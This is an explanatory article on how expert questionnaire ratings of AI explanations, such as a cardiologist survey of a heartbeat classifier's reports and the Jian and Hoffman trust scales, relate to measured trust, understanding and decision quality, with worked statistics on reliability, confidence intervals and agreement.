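# Expert trust ratings of AI explanations: what they measure and how they relate to decision quality

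## What an expert rating study is

An expert rating study asks specialists, such as doctors or engineers, to look at an artificial intelligence (AI) system's output and an explanation of that output, then fill in a questionnaire, usually about trust, clarity or usefulness. Researchers run these studies because many AI models are too complex for anyone to see why they produced a given answer, and specialists may be reluctant to act on an answer they cannot follow. The field that tries to explain these answers is called explainable AI (XAI).

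In a recent example, *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, Khalid, Hussain and colleagues (2026) built CLARITY-AI 2.0, which classifies heartbeats as normal or abnormal and attaches a short written report to each classification. They showed some of these reports to 12 practising cardiologists, and 11 agreed that the report increased their trust in the model's prediction.

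### The cardiologist survey

To produce the reports, software first reduces each heartbeat to 40 measurements, including the duration of the QRS complex, the tall spike on a heart trace that marks the electrical activation of the main pumping chambers. A classifier uses these measurements to assign a label and a confidence level. Another program calculates how strongly each measurement pushed the classifier towards "normal" or "abnormal". The few measurements with the strongest influence go into a prompt for a large language model, which describes them in plain sentences and is instructed to use only the evidence supplied.

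For one abnormal beat, the cardiologists saw the heart trace, a chart of the factors and their weights, and a text explanation. According to the text, the label was based mainly on a very wide QRS complex (162 milliseconds) and an inverted T-wave, both strong signs of a premature ventricular contraction, a type of early extra beat. The report for a normal beat cited a narrow QRS complex (84 milliseconds), a steady rhythm and an upright T-wave. All 12 cardiologists read the same reports in random order and rated five statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

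| Statement | Agree or strongly agree | Neutral | Disagree or strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation of the normal beat is plausible | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| The explanation of the abnormal beat is clear | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| The report increases trust | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| The report provides new clinical insights | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Comfortable using it as a diagnostic aid | 9 | 2 | 1 |

Even within the table, trust and willingness to use the tool come apart a little. Since 11 cardiologists reported more trust and only nine were comfortable using the system, at least two must have trusted it more without being ready to use it. (With 12 raters all of these proportions are rough: the 95% confidence interval for the trust item runs from 61.5% to 99.8%.)

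In the protocol that Khalid and colleagues describe, the cardiologists never made a diagnosis, with or without the report, and no comparison group saw the classification alone. The cardiologists who agreed that the report "increases trust" were therefore comparing it with a situation they had to imagine. Both example reports explain correct classifications, but the classifier does make mistakes. On its main test set, it caught 92.5% of abnormal beats, and 93.1% of the beats it flagged were abnormal. How the cardiologists would have rated a fluent report on one of the missed beats is unknown.

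The paper's discussion describes the survey as an assessment of perceived clarity, trust and utility, not of diagnostic impact in practice. Readers who skip the discussion will come away with a stronger claim, because the introduction lists among the contributions that the explanations "significantly enhance diagnostic confidence", and the conclusion presents the survey as confirmation of the system's practical value.

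The cardiologist survey has only ratings, but *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a study of heart sounds, also measured accuracy. In one arm, participants listened to a recording, classified it as normal or abnormal and stated their confidence. Then they received the AI recommendation, could listen again, and gave a second classification. They rated their trust after every fifth recording. The researchers scored both classifications against gold-standard diagnoses, so they could compare the trust ratings with accuracy before and after the advice.

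In this respect it is ordinary. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI output on medical images. In 21 of them, the researchers recorded clinicians' perceptions without measuring whether the explanations changed their diagnostic behaviour. The median study had 10 clinicians, so a panel of 12 is slightly larger than the median.

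Khalid and colleagues went further than most of the field by asking experts at all. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports that a keyword search of 18,254 papers on explainable AI found 128, or 0.7%, with any human evaluation. The search may have missed some, but the true share is probably still small. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study of explanations for cardiovascular staff, sets out three levels of evaluation: computed proxies that involve no people, simplified experiments with laypeople, and domain experts performing real tasks. The cardiologist survey doesn't fit neatly into any of these levels because it involved domain experts but didn't have them perform a real task.

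### Decision support and kinds of explanation

CLARITY-AI 2.0 is a decision-support system, software that gives a person a prediction or recommendation but leaves the final decision to them. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), the report of an expert seminar on evaluating explanations, gives another example. One bed has opened in an intensive care unit. A model ranks the waiting patients by urgency, and a nurse decides whom to admit. The right patient still gets the bed if the nurse notices that the ranking is wrong, but the wrong patient may get it if the nurse overrules a correct ranking. The quality of the decisions therefore depends on the nurse's judgment as well as the model's accuracy, and explanations are supposed to help with that judgment.

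An explanation, in this literature, is anything shown with an AI output to say why the system gave it. The simplest kind to describe is a list of factor weights. The CLARITY-AI charts use a popular method called SHAP (short for Shapley additive explanations), which borrows from game theory a rule for dividing a result among the inputs that contributed to it. It starts from a base value φ₀, the model's average prediction, and assigns each of the 40 measurements a positive or negative contribution φⱼ, such that

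prediction = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ₄₀.

A wide QRS complex gets a positive contribution, which pushes the prediction towards "abnormal". A narrow one gets a negative contribution.

Heat maps do something similar for images. They colour the regions that most influenced the output, so a radiologist can see whether the model responded to the lung or to a label in the corner of the X-ray. Medical imaging relies on them heavily, and 20 of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed used the same heat-map method, Grad-CAM.

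Other explanations work by comparison. A system can show a similar earlier patient for whom it reached the same conclusion, or a prototype that represents a whole class of patients. A counterfactual describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For the abnormal heartbeat, it might give the QRS duration below which the classifier would have labeled the beat normal. In the intensive care example, it would describe how patient B's data would have to differ for the model to rank B above patient A.

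Another form of explanation is the written rationale, which gives the reasons in sentences. The CLARITY-AI report is a written rationale built from factor weights. The cardiologists saw it next to a chart of the same weights, so it is impossible to tell from their ratings whether the chart or the text persuaded them. An explanation in any form can be convincing without accurately describing what produced the output.

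### The Likert item

The cardiologists responded to Likert items, named after the American psychologist Rensis Likert. A Likert item is one statement with ordered response options, usually running from strong disagreement to strong agreement. *Differential Item Functioning Analysis of Likert Scales* describes the standard scoring procedure, in which researchers assign a number to each option, reverse the numbers for negatively worded statements, and add up a respondent's answers to get a score for the whole scale. Strictly speaking, a Likert scale consists of several items that all concern one trait. Khalid and colleagues reported their five items one by one and merged "agree" with "strongly agree", so readers cannot tell from their table how strongly anyone agreed.

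Small choices in the format, such as the number of options, affect the answers. A scale with an even number of options has no neutral midpoint, so respondents have to lean one way. One cardiologist was neutral on whether the report increased trust. On a four-point scale, that cardiologist would have had to choose a side, and the number who agreed would have been 11 or 12 out of 12.

*Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, a set of guidelines for building questionnaires, recommends statements with degrees of agreement for attitudes and beliefs, and direct questions for facts and behaviour. Trust is an attitude, so agreement statements suit it. But if a cardiologist strongly agrees that a diagnosis is correct, the rating only records a belief, and somebody still has to check the diagnosis.

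### The expert as judge and as user

Experts fill in rating forms as judges or as users. Judges check whether an output is correct, using professional knowledge or a reference standard, while users report their attitude to a tool.

*Comprehensive Echocardiography Interpretation Using Video and Multiview Vision-Language AI* (Takizawa, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2026) used cardiologists mainly to judge written reports that a model produced from ultrasound videos of the heart. Three board-certified cardiologists scored the reports for 100 cases on diagnostic accuracy, completeness and clinical usefulness, from 1 ("poor") to 5 ("excellent"). The median score was 4 on each. The videos came with measurements, so the researchers could also check two findings directly. The reports correctly categorized the enlargement of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, in 80% of cases and the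 motion of its walls in 60%.

A median accuracy score of "good" and 60% agreement on an important finding do not necessarily contradict each other. The cardiologists were scoring whole reports, and a small difference in measurement can change the category of a finding. A ventricle that pumps out 55% of its blood with each beat counts as normal, while one that pumps out 54% counts as mildly reduced. Still, the comparison with measurements revealed a weakness that the scores had not. That comparison was possible only because a judge who gives a score is making a claim about something outside the judge.

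Some groups try to make the judging more systematic. *EchoPeer*, a protocol recommended by a Korean cardiology society, grades heart-ultrasound reports in fixed steps for safety, diagnostic precision and clinical utility, with 25 weighted items for precision alone. In a pilot with cardiology fellows and junior staff, scores rose with the level of training, which is some evidence that they reflect skill.

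A user's rating cannot be checked in the same way. If a cardiologist reports that a chart increased her trust, no ultrasound measurement can show her to be mistaken, because she is describing her own state of mind. Her report would be just as true if the classifier were wrong. The rating is still useful to a hospital that plans to buy the tool and wants to know whether its staff will be willing to use it.

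Both kinds of rating use the same five-point form, which makes them easy to confuse. In the CLARITY-AI survey, cardiologists answer the items on trust and on comfort with the tool as users. The item on whether the explanation of the normal beat is plausible falls in between, because answering it takes cardiological knowledge, but the protocol does not describe comparing the answers with a reference. When the results are reported together as five percentages, they all look like assessments of the system.

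Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, keep expert ratings and correctness further apart. Clinicians use their checklist to rate an explanation's relevance, coherence and actionability on four-point scales. Correctness is a separate item, measured as the fraction of explanations that match the ground truth, where one exists. Brankovic and colleagues also warn that a combined score across the three clinical ratings means little beyond a general impression of usability. The seminar report by Stumpf and colleagues also separates domain experts from system users. In its medical example, domain experts spot model errors and supply corrections before deployment, and system users carry out the end task afterwards, though the same cardiologist might well do both.

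### From high ratings to better decisions

High ratings seldom appear in a paper for their own sake. They are there to support the claim that the system will do some good, and the reasoning, usually unstated, runs roughly as follows:

1. Experts rate the explanation highly.
2. High ratings reflect justified trust, that is, trust that fits how good the system actually is.
3. Justified trust leads to better decisions.
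4. So the explanation improves decisions.

A survey like the one with 12 cardiologists supplies the first premise and nothing else.

*Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) discusses the assumption in many studies that explanations increase trust, which Kästner and colleagues call the explainability-trust hypothesis. An explanation can be useful by indicating that a prediction is right or by exposing one that is wrong, and the hypothesis covers only the first case. When the prediction is wrong, a good explanation ought to lower trust. "The report increased my trust" is therefore a good sign if the prediction was right and a bad sign if it was wrong, and the rating alone does not show which. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), a review of papers on AI ethics, found the same assumption that explainability will "build trust", along with little discussion of whether the explanations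 were accurate.

Suppose the software behind the heartbeat reports misreads a noisy trace and records a QRS duration of 162 milliseconds for a normal beat. The classifier labels the beat abnormal, and the language model, instructed to use only the numbers supplied, writes a lucid paragraph about a very wide QRS complex. A cardiologist who reads the paragraph without checking the trace has good reason to find it clear and plausible. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses the term "white box paradox" for the danger that a persuasive explanation of incorrect advice will create unearned trust in the system.

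The third premise looks safer, but it can also fail, because justified trust does not always improve a decision. Many cardiologists would recognise a premature ventricular contraction with such a wide QRS complex unaided. One who reads the report and rightly trusts it will make the same diagnosis she would have made without it. Advice improves a decision only if it corrects a mistake the expert would otherwise have made and the expert follows it. Stumpf and colleagues accordingly list self-reported trust, observed reliance and the joint performance of human and AI as separate criteria with separate measures.

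The conclusion also doesn't follow from the third premise. Even if cardiologists diagnosed better with CLARITY-AI 2.0 than without it, the classification alone might account for the whole gain, with the report adding only reading time. To tell whether the explanation helped, researchers need a group that sees the AI output without it. In the intensive care study that Stumpf and colleagues outline, some nurses would see only the model's ranking, and others would see the same ranking with an explanation.

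## What a trust questionnaire measures

Inferring justified trust from high ratings assumes that the ratings measure trust. Most researchers on human–AI interaction define trust as the attitude that a system will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and something is at stake. Researchers cannot observe this attitude directly, so they need separate evidence that questionnaire answers depend on it and not on, for instance, the fluency of the report.

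### Reliability, validity and factors

A questionnaire is reliable if its results are consistent. With several items, the usual check is whether people who score high on one item also score high on the others. Researchers express this as a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of answers rise and fall in perfect step, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one always falls as the other rises. Cronbach's alpha condenses all the correlations into one figure. For k items of similar spread with an average correlation of r,

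α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If the items have an average correlation of .5, twelve items give an alpha of .92 and three give .75. By the same formula, a single item has a reliability of .5. Adding items raises reliability because the effects of lapses in attention and odd wording partly cancel out. An alpha above .8 is usually considered good.

A questionnaire can be consistent without measuring trust. If a panel of cardiologists answered twelve items about trust according to how much they admired the explanations' prose, alpha would be very high, but the questionnaire would be measuring admiration for the prose. Construct validity is the degree to which a questionnaire measures what it is named after, and no single number captures it. Scores should correlate with measures of related attitudes, though not so strongly that the two are indistinguishable. They should be higher for a good system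 than for a bad one. If researchers want to draw conclusions about decisions, the scores should also predict what people do.

The items should also group together as the theory says, and factor analysis tests whether they do. It identifies a small number of hidden variables, called factors, that could have produced the correlations between the items. An item's loading is the strength of its link to a factor. If a single factor explains how all the items are related, the correlation between any two of them should equal the product of their loadings. In an exploratory analysis, researchers use the data to estimate how many factors there are. In a confirmatory analysis, they propose a structure in advance and calculate how far the correlations it predicts differ from the observed ones.

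### The Jian scale

The most common trust questionnaire in AI research dates from 2000, when Jian, Bisantz and Drury published it for automated systems in general. Papers abbreviate it as TPA or TIAS. Respondents rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system", and seven are positive, such as "The system is reliable" and "I am familiar with the system". Under the original scoring, researchers reverse the five negative answers and average all 12 into one trust score.

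The evidence behind the scale is weaker than its popularity suggests. Jian's group had people supply and compare words related to trust, sorted the words into clusters, and derived the items from the clusters. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for human–robot interaction, point out in its entry *Trust in Automation* (2025) that the group tested words, while the finished scale consists of statements. They found no account of how the words became statements and no reported test of validity, and they could not tell whether anyone had tested the statements at all. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues also found that the original version is skewed toward positive ratings, in *Positive bias in the Trust in Automated Systems Survey* (2019).

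The questionnaire gives a single score because ratings of trust and distrust had a correlation of about −.95, and Jian's group concluded that the two are opposite ends of one dimension. But the ratings used to develop the questionnaire were of words. People may well treat "trust" and "distrust" as opposite in meaning and still have mixed feelings about a particular machine.

In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) tested the validity of the Jian scale with 1,485 US residents. Each participant watched two short videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot, in which one system behaved well and the other badly. In the bad versions, the car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing, and the chatbot stated that 50 is bigger than 5,000. After each video, participants filled in the scale, with "AI" in place of "system", and several related questionnaires.

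A single factor did not fit the answers. It gave "The AI is deceptive" a loading of .59 and "The AI behaves in an underhanded manner" a loading of .48, which implies a correlation of only .59 × .48 = .28 between two statements that mean nearly the same thing. With separate factors for trust and distrust, the loadings rose to .74 and .68, and the implied correlation to .50. The CFI, a common index of overall fit, rose from .887 to .952, just over the .95 that researchers look for. The RMSEA, another index, fell from .157 to .103, but it should be below .06. Two factors therefore fit the answers much better than one, though not well by every standard. The trust and distrust scores correlated at −.70, which is strong but well short of −.95.

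A blended score can hide this difference. Someone who has never used a chatbot, and so has no grounds for trust or distrust, might answer "not at all" to all 12 statements. Reversing the answers to the five negative statements turns them from 1 into 7, so the average is (7 × 1 + 5 × 7) / 12 = 3.5. Someone who has seen the chatbot write excellent poems and botch scientific references might answer 6 to everything, which gives an average of (7 × 6 + 5 × 2) / 12 = 4.3. Both scores are close to the midpoint of 4, although the first person has no opinion and the second both trusts and distrusts the chatbot strongly.

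The two factors may be an effect of wording, because the five distrust items are also the only negatively worded ones, and people may simply respond differently to negative statements. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this but think theory favours a real distinction, partly because positive feelings correlated at .41 with trust and only −.17 with distrust. If trust and distrust were simply opposites, the two correlations should be equal in size. This result is suggestive, but a habit of answering pleasant-sounding statements generously could also produce it. Under either explanation, their advice to average the seven trust items and the five distrust items separately and report both scores still holds.

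*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) again found two factors but instead recommends a single score, largely because alpha for the whole scale was .94. The paper reports two studies of the full scale, with 270 people each, in which participants read a short description of an AI application, such as a self-driving car, an assistant for choosing a phone plan or a medical diagnosis app. The descriptions varied how well the application performed in one study and how much integrity it showed in the other. Trust scores were 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations higher for the better version, a very large difference.

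A high alpha is weak evidence that the twelve items measure one thing. Suppose that the seven trust items correlate at .7 with one another, that the five distrust items do the same after reverse-scoring, and that trust items correlate with distrust items at only .4. The average correlation across all 66 pairs is then .54, which gives an alpha of .93 even though the items measure two different things. Scharowski and colleagues therefore have the stronger argument.

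The Australian team also built a short form for studies that measure trust repeatedly, since stopping to answer 12 questions disrupts the work. Its three items cover confidence in the AI, the AI's reliability, and whether the respondent can trust it. In two further studies, with 182 and 180 people, the short form distinguished good versions from bad ones about as well as the full scale. Its alpha was .97, which implies an average correlation of about .92 between items. The short form is convenient for frequent use, but its items are close to one question asked three times and leave out most of what the 12 items were supposed to cover.

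Neither validation tested the scale against behaviour. Participants in the video study never used an AI system or took its advice. The Australian team did measure intentions, with items such as "I would follow the system's recommendation". In its first two studies, trust scores and background variables together explained more than 70% of the variance in intentions between participants. But people rated their trust and intentions in one sitting, about a system they had only read about, and the team calls for studies of actual behaviour. Both validations also used stark contrasts. A scale that separates a sound chatbot from one that cannot compare 50 with 5,000 may still fail to distinguish a heartbeat classifier that catches 92% of abnormal beats from one that catches 85%.

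### The Hoffman scale and home-made items

In *Measures for explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) assembled a trust scale specifically for systems that explain themselves. Its eight statements come from existing scales, mostly one by Cahour and Forzy, and each has five response options from strong agreement to strong disagreement. Respondents rate, among other things, whether they are confident in the tool and like using it for decisions, and whether it works quickly, has predictable outputs and does better than a novice.

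One item describes the tool as very reliable and adds that the respondent "can count on it to be correct all the time". No classifier of heartbeats or skin lesions is correct all the time, so on this item at least, a higher score is a sign of worse judgment. A cardiologist who knows the error rate ought to disagree, which lowers her trust score.

Hoffman and colleagues published the scale without testing its validity. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the video experiment, tested it. The eight items fitted a single factor reasonably well, alpha was .95, and the good chatbot scored 3.55 and the bad one 1.73. The Hoffman scale also correlated at .93 with the trust items of the Jian scale, so the two are nearly interchangeable as measures of trust. The Jian scale has the advantage of also covering distrust. Hoffman and colleagues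 had insisted that a trust measure must be sensitive to mistrust and distrust, yet only one of their eight items, "I am wary of the [tool]", is negative.

The same paper includes a separate scale for satisfaction with an explanation. Its seven items concern, among other things, whether the explanation is detailed enough, seems complete and is useful. Hoffman and colleagues rightly keep this scale separate from trust, since a person can find an explanation satisfying and conclude from it that the system is no good. They also warn that people may feel satisfied with an explanation when their understanding is incomplete or wrong.

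Many researchers write their own questions instead of using these instruments. A 2021 review cited in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* found 30 separate scales for aspects of trust in automation, but the most common choice was still a custom measure, often a single item. The CLARITY-AI survey's item on whether the report increases trust is one such measure. A single item is quick and can be adequate for something simple. Scharowski and colleagues used one themselves to check that viewers found the car riskier than the chatbot.

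Measuring trust with a single question has several drawbacks. With only one answer per person, researchers cannot calculate internal consistency, so they don't know how much of the result is noise. Readers cannot compare the result with those of studies that worded the question differently. There is also no evidence of how respondents understood the question. A cardiologist who agrees that a report "increases trust" might be thinking of the diagnosis, the software, or the people who built it. Adapting a tested scale solves only part of the problem, because changing the wording can change what people are rating. More than half of the publications in one survey had made such changes, and researchers rarely recheck the scale afterwards.

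### When separate ratings move together

If one item is too few, a questionnaire can ask separately about trust in the prediction, the system's trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested how far people distinguish between such items when they answer.

The participants were 418 adults in the UK, recruited through an online panel and matched to the population by sex, age and region. Each participant saw 15 images of skin lesions, each with the output of an AI system that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The display showed a melanoma score from 0 to 100, a reliability score for how closely the image resembled the system's training data, and a heat map. For each image, participants used three sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in the prediction, how trustworthy it seemed, and how accurate they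 estimated it to be. The 10% of participants who estimated accuracy best earned a small bonus. Before and after the task, all participants also completed the Trust in AI Scale, a general 30-item questionnaire.

Ventura and colleagues varied the introduction and the cases. The introduction came in five versions, which ranged from no example predictions to a full account with a demonstration of the system's limits. The demonstration showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same lesion could change the prediction. The 15 cases came in five sets, and the system made more mistakes in some sets than in others.

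Ratings on the three sliders were strongly correlated, at .93 for trust and trustworthiness, .91 for trustworthiness and estimated accuracy, and .87 for trust and estimated accuracy. The researchers merged trust and trustworthiness into one measure for the rest of the analysis. They concede that the three ratings had "limited discriminant validity", meaning that participants may not have told the concepts apart.

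The set of cases participants saw accounted for 0.2% of the variance in the general trust scale, 6.4% in case-by-case trust and 6.8% in estimated accuracy. A model that added background variables explained about 17% of the variance in the general scale. The only one of these variables that clearly mattered was the participant's general tendency to trust automated systems, which participants had reported before they knew anything about this one. A general trust score collected at the end of a study may therefore reflect the respondent's temperament more than the system's performance.

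The case-by-case ratings did better, but 6.4% is still small given that the system's actual performance differed between sets. Ventura and colleagues also analysed how far each person's ratings lay from the system's true performance. The set of cases explained much more of the variation in these distances, about 31% for case-by-case trust. They take this as a sign that participants noticed differences in quality, but the result partly follows from how the distances were calculated. Several of these performance benchmarks differed between sets, so the distances would have differed even if every participant had given identical ratings.

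The introductions had modest effects on trust. People who had seen the demonstration of the system's limits gave an average case-by-case trust rating of about 73, compared with 67 for those who had seen no examples. That group had also received more information of other kinds, so it isn't clear that seeing the limits raised their trust. Trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases.

The correlations are the most useful result for anyone designing an expert survey. With an average correlation of .90, the ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy are worth about 1.1 independent ratings, by the usual formula for k correlated measurements, k / (1 + (k − 1)r). The halo effect, in which a general impression influences every specific answer, would produce this pattern. So would sensible reasoning, since somebody who thinks a prediction is accurate has good reason to trust it. In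 both cases the extra ratings add little evidence, and researchers who report them should also report the correlations between them.

The participants were not experts, which limits how far the result carries over to specialists. They had learned a rule of thumb for spotting melanoma from a short introduction and had little basis for judging accuracy except the display. A dermatologist can examine the lesion herself and might well report that a prediction is right but the explanation poor. A panel of dermatologists using the same sliders could show whether specialists distinguish more between accuracy and explanation quality. All the measures in the study were also self-reports, as participants rated predictions but made no diagnoses that the researchers could have scored.

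### What the numbers can bear

The answers to a Likert item are ordered, but the steps between them need not be equal. The distance from "neutral" to "agree" may differ from the distance from "agree" to "strongly agree". Researchers who code the options from 1 to 5 and calculate a mean assume that these distances are equal.

Assuming that the response options are equally spaced sometimes decides the result. For example, if all 12 members of a panel "agree" that explanation A is clear, while seven "strongly agree" and five are neutral about explanation B, the usual 1-to-5 coding gives A a mean of 4.00 and B a mean of 4.17. But if "strongly agree" is coded as 4.5, because people see it as only half a step above "agree", B's mean falls to 3.88, below A's. Both codings keep the options in the same order, and nothing in the answers favours one coding over the other.

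Means also hide disagreement. If 12 doctors all answer "agree", the mean is 4.0. If nine answer "strongly agree" and three answer "strongly disagree", the mean is still 4.0. Those three might be the ones who noticed that the explanation cites the wrong part of the scan. The median, which is the middle answer, doesn't assume equal steps between options, but it is 5 in the split panel and so doesn't reveal the dissent either. For a small panel, the best and easiest solution is to print how many people chose each option.

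Means can still be useful. Averages over many items and many people are less sensitive to the coding, and researchers can check them with statistical tests that use only the rank order of the answers. Scharowski and colleagues ran such tests alongside their comparisons of means, because their data did not meet the usual statistical assumptions, and got much the same results. But they had nearly 3,000 completed questionnaires and very large differences between conditions, and a panel of 12 has neither.

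Agreement between raters is another figure that can look more impressive than it is. If 11 of 12 people tick "agree" on each item, almost any two raters will match most of the time whatever they are looking at. Two raters who each tick "agree" 11 times out of 12 purely at random will give the same answer in (11/12)² + (1/12)² = 85% of cases. Cohen's kappa, a common index of agreement, corrects for this:

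κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two raters with 85% agreement in this situation have a kappa of about zero.

Kappa measures reliability, so even a high value shows only that the raters agree with one another, and they may all be wrong. For example, twelve cardiologists who read the same fluent report may all find it plausible even though it is based on a misread heart trace. They would have to compare the report with the trace to find the error.

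### Eleven out of twelve

In the survey, 11 of 12 cardiologists (92%) agreed that the report increased their trust. Twelve people are too few for a precise estimate of the share of all cardiologists who would agree. If the panel were a random sample, that share could still be quite different from 92%, and a confidence interval would give the range of shares that fit the result.

The textbook formula takes the observed share p and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of people. For 11 of 12 this gives 76% to 107%, which is absurd at the upper end. The Wilson interval avoids the problem by working backwards. For each possible true share, it asks whether a sample share of 92% would lie within 1.96 standard errors, and it keeps the shares that pass. With z = 1.96, the limits are

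[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For p = 11/12 and n = 12, the Wilson interval is about 65% to 99%. (The more conservative Clopper-Pearson method gives 61.5% to 99.8%.) The survey is therefore compatible with nearly all cardiologists approving, but also with a third not approving. Nine of the 12 agreed with the item on comfort with the tool, which gives a Wilson interval of 47% to 91%, so the survey doesn't show that most cardiologists would be comfortable with it. If the 11 of 12 result had instead been 110 of 120, the rate would still be 92%, but the interval would be 85% to 95%.

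These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from sampling cardiologists. They treat the reports as fixed, although the panel saw just two examples and might have rated reports on a different pair of heartbeats higher or lower. Reducing that uncertainty would require more reports, not more cardiologists.

The calculation also assumes that every cardiologist was equally likely to join the panel, which is rarely true of volunteers. Suppose that 70% of all cardiologists would say the report increases their trust, and that these cardiologists are three times as likely as the others to accept an invitation to an AI study. The expected share on the panel is (3 × 0.7) / (3 × 0.7 + 0.3) = 87.5%, or between 10 and 11 people out of 12. Recruiting 120 people in the same way would make the result more misleading, because the interval would narrow around the biased share. If 105 of them agreed, the interval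 would be 80% to 92%, which excludes the true figure of 70%.

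## What experts can judge when they rate clarity, transparency and consistency

Even a large, representative panel of experts can rate only what it sees, which is usually the case, the AI's output and the explanation. Questionnaires often ask experts about clarity, transparency and consistency as well as trust. Experts can check some aspects of each of these three qualities from that material, but other aspects would require further tests.

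### Clarity

A typical clarity item is the CLARITY-AI statement that the explanation of the abnormal beat is clear. The cardiologists were well placed to judge this because they knew whether they could read the chart, recognise the terms and follow the sentences. However, they could not observe whether their resulting understanding was right.

Felt understanding is the sense of having understood, while tested understanding is the ability to use what one has understood, for example to predict what the system will do with a new case or to work out what to correct when it makes a mistake. To test a cardiologist's understanding of the heartbeat classifier, a researcher might describe a beat with a QRS complex of 125 milliseconds and an upright T-wave and ask which label the classifier will give it.

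In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds in 200 university-educated people recruited online. Participants looked at wavy curves and predicted whether an AI would label each one A or B. The researchers simulated the AI, so they knew its exact rule. It labelled a curve A if one short stretch contained an added peak, and B if that stretch contained an added valley. A heat map highlighted the stretch that the decision supposedly depended on. One group saw heat maps in exactly the right place. The researchers shifted the other three groups' heat maps so that they overlapped the right stretch by only 85%, 70% or 55%. Everybody practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it.

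People with fully correct heat maps predicted 69% of the labels correctly, and people whose heat maps had 55% overlap with the correct ones predicted 52.5%. Guessing would give 50%. In the first group, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 37% in the second. Accuracy above chance was therefore almost nine-tenths lower in the second group, while felt understanding was only a little over a third lower.

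Participants rated five aspects of the explanations. These ratings correlated at .65 to .83 with one another but at no more than .24 with prediction accuracy. The correlation with accuracy was stronger, at .28 to .43, among people with fully correct heat maps, and mostly near zero in the other groups. This is a problem for using ratings to judge whether explanations are good, because the ratings were informative only when the explanations were already correct.

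The two tests of understanding also sometimes gave different results. Of the people shown correct heat maps, 23 predicted at least 80% of the labels, but only 12 of these could name the rule.

Baer and colleagues chose meaningless curves so that nobody could use prior knowledge. Cardiologists already know a lot about heartbeats, which makes their understanding of a classifier harder to test. CLARITY-AI 2.0 labels about 99% of beats correctly on its main test set, so a cardiologist who ignored the explanations and diagnosed each beat would predict nearly all of its labels. A fair test would need many beats that the classifier gets wrong, because predicting the classifier differs from diagnosing the patient only on those beats.

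### Transparency

On transparency items, experts rate whether they seem able to see how a system works. In *Explainable neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence for automated interpretation of corneal topography* (Wang and Qin, 2026), two corneal specialists scored how traceable the reasoning was in AI reports on the shape of the cornea. Specialists can judge how much such a report discloses, including which measurements it lists and whether each step leads to the next, but they cannot tell whether the disclosed reasons are the real ones, because the report could look the same either way.

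Khalid and colleagues call the process behind their heartbeat reports "perfectly transparent". The cardiologists could check that the text matched the SHAP chart beside it, but only someone with access to the model could test whether the chart describes the classifier correctly, for instance by changing the QRS duration and observing the output.

Some questionnaires ask for this judgment anyway. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) asked 15 people to rate explanations of AI loan recommendations on correctness, among other things. Participants could judge whether the reasons were sensible for a loan decision, but not whether the model had used them, except perhaps in an interactive version where they could question the system.

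### Four meanings of consistency

"The explanation is consistent" can mean at least four things, and a rater needs different material to check each of them.

| Meaning | Example of a failure | What the rater needs |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation agrees with itself | It describes the rhythm as perfectly regular and the beat as early | The explanation |
| It agrees with the output | It lists only normal findings for a beat labelled abnormal | The explanation and the label |
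| It agrees with domain knowledge | It treats a narrow QRS complex as a sign of a premature ventricular contraction | The explanation and medical training |
| Similar cases get similar explanations | Two nearly identical beats get the same label for unrelated reasons | Explanations of several cases, and often access to the model |

A single item often combines several of these qualities. The scoring guide in *DeepArrhythmia* (2026), which presents a system for classifying heartbeats, has one item for whether the described findings are "medically plausible and internally consistent". An explanation that treats narrow QRS complexes as a sign of premature ventricular contractions throughout is internally consistent but medically false. If an evaluator gives it 2 out of 5, nobody can tell from the score whether she found it implausible or inconsistent. The guide handles agreement with the output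 better, with a separate item for whether the explanation provides convincing evidence for the label.

An expert can judge the first three meanings from a single case. The CLARITY-AI panel could not judge the fourth because it saw only one normal and one abnormal beat.

The simplest way to test the fourth is to give a system the same case repeatedly. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) put 150 medical exam questions to six language models, ten times each, and asked for an answer and a short list of the clinical factors behind it. Depending on the model, 73% to 96% of the runs gave the same answer, and the reasoning was worded similarly each time. But the lists of factors overlapped by only 3% to 14% on average. Overlap is the number of shared factors divided by the number of distinct factors across both lists, so two lists of five with one factor in common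 score 1/9, or 11%. Synonyms may account for some of the difference. Still, a doctor who read only one of the ten answers could not have known that the next might cite other reasons.

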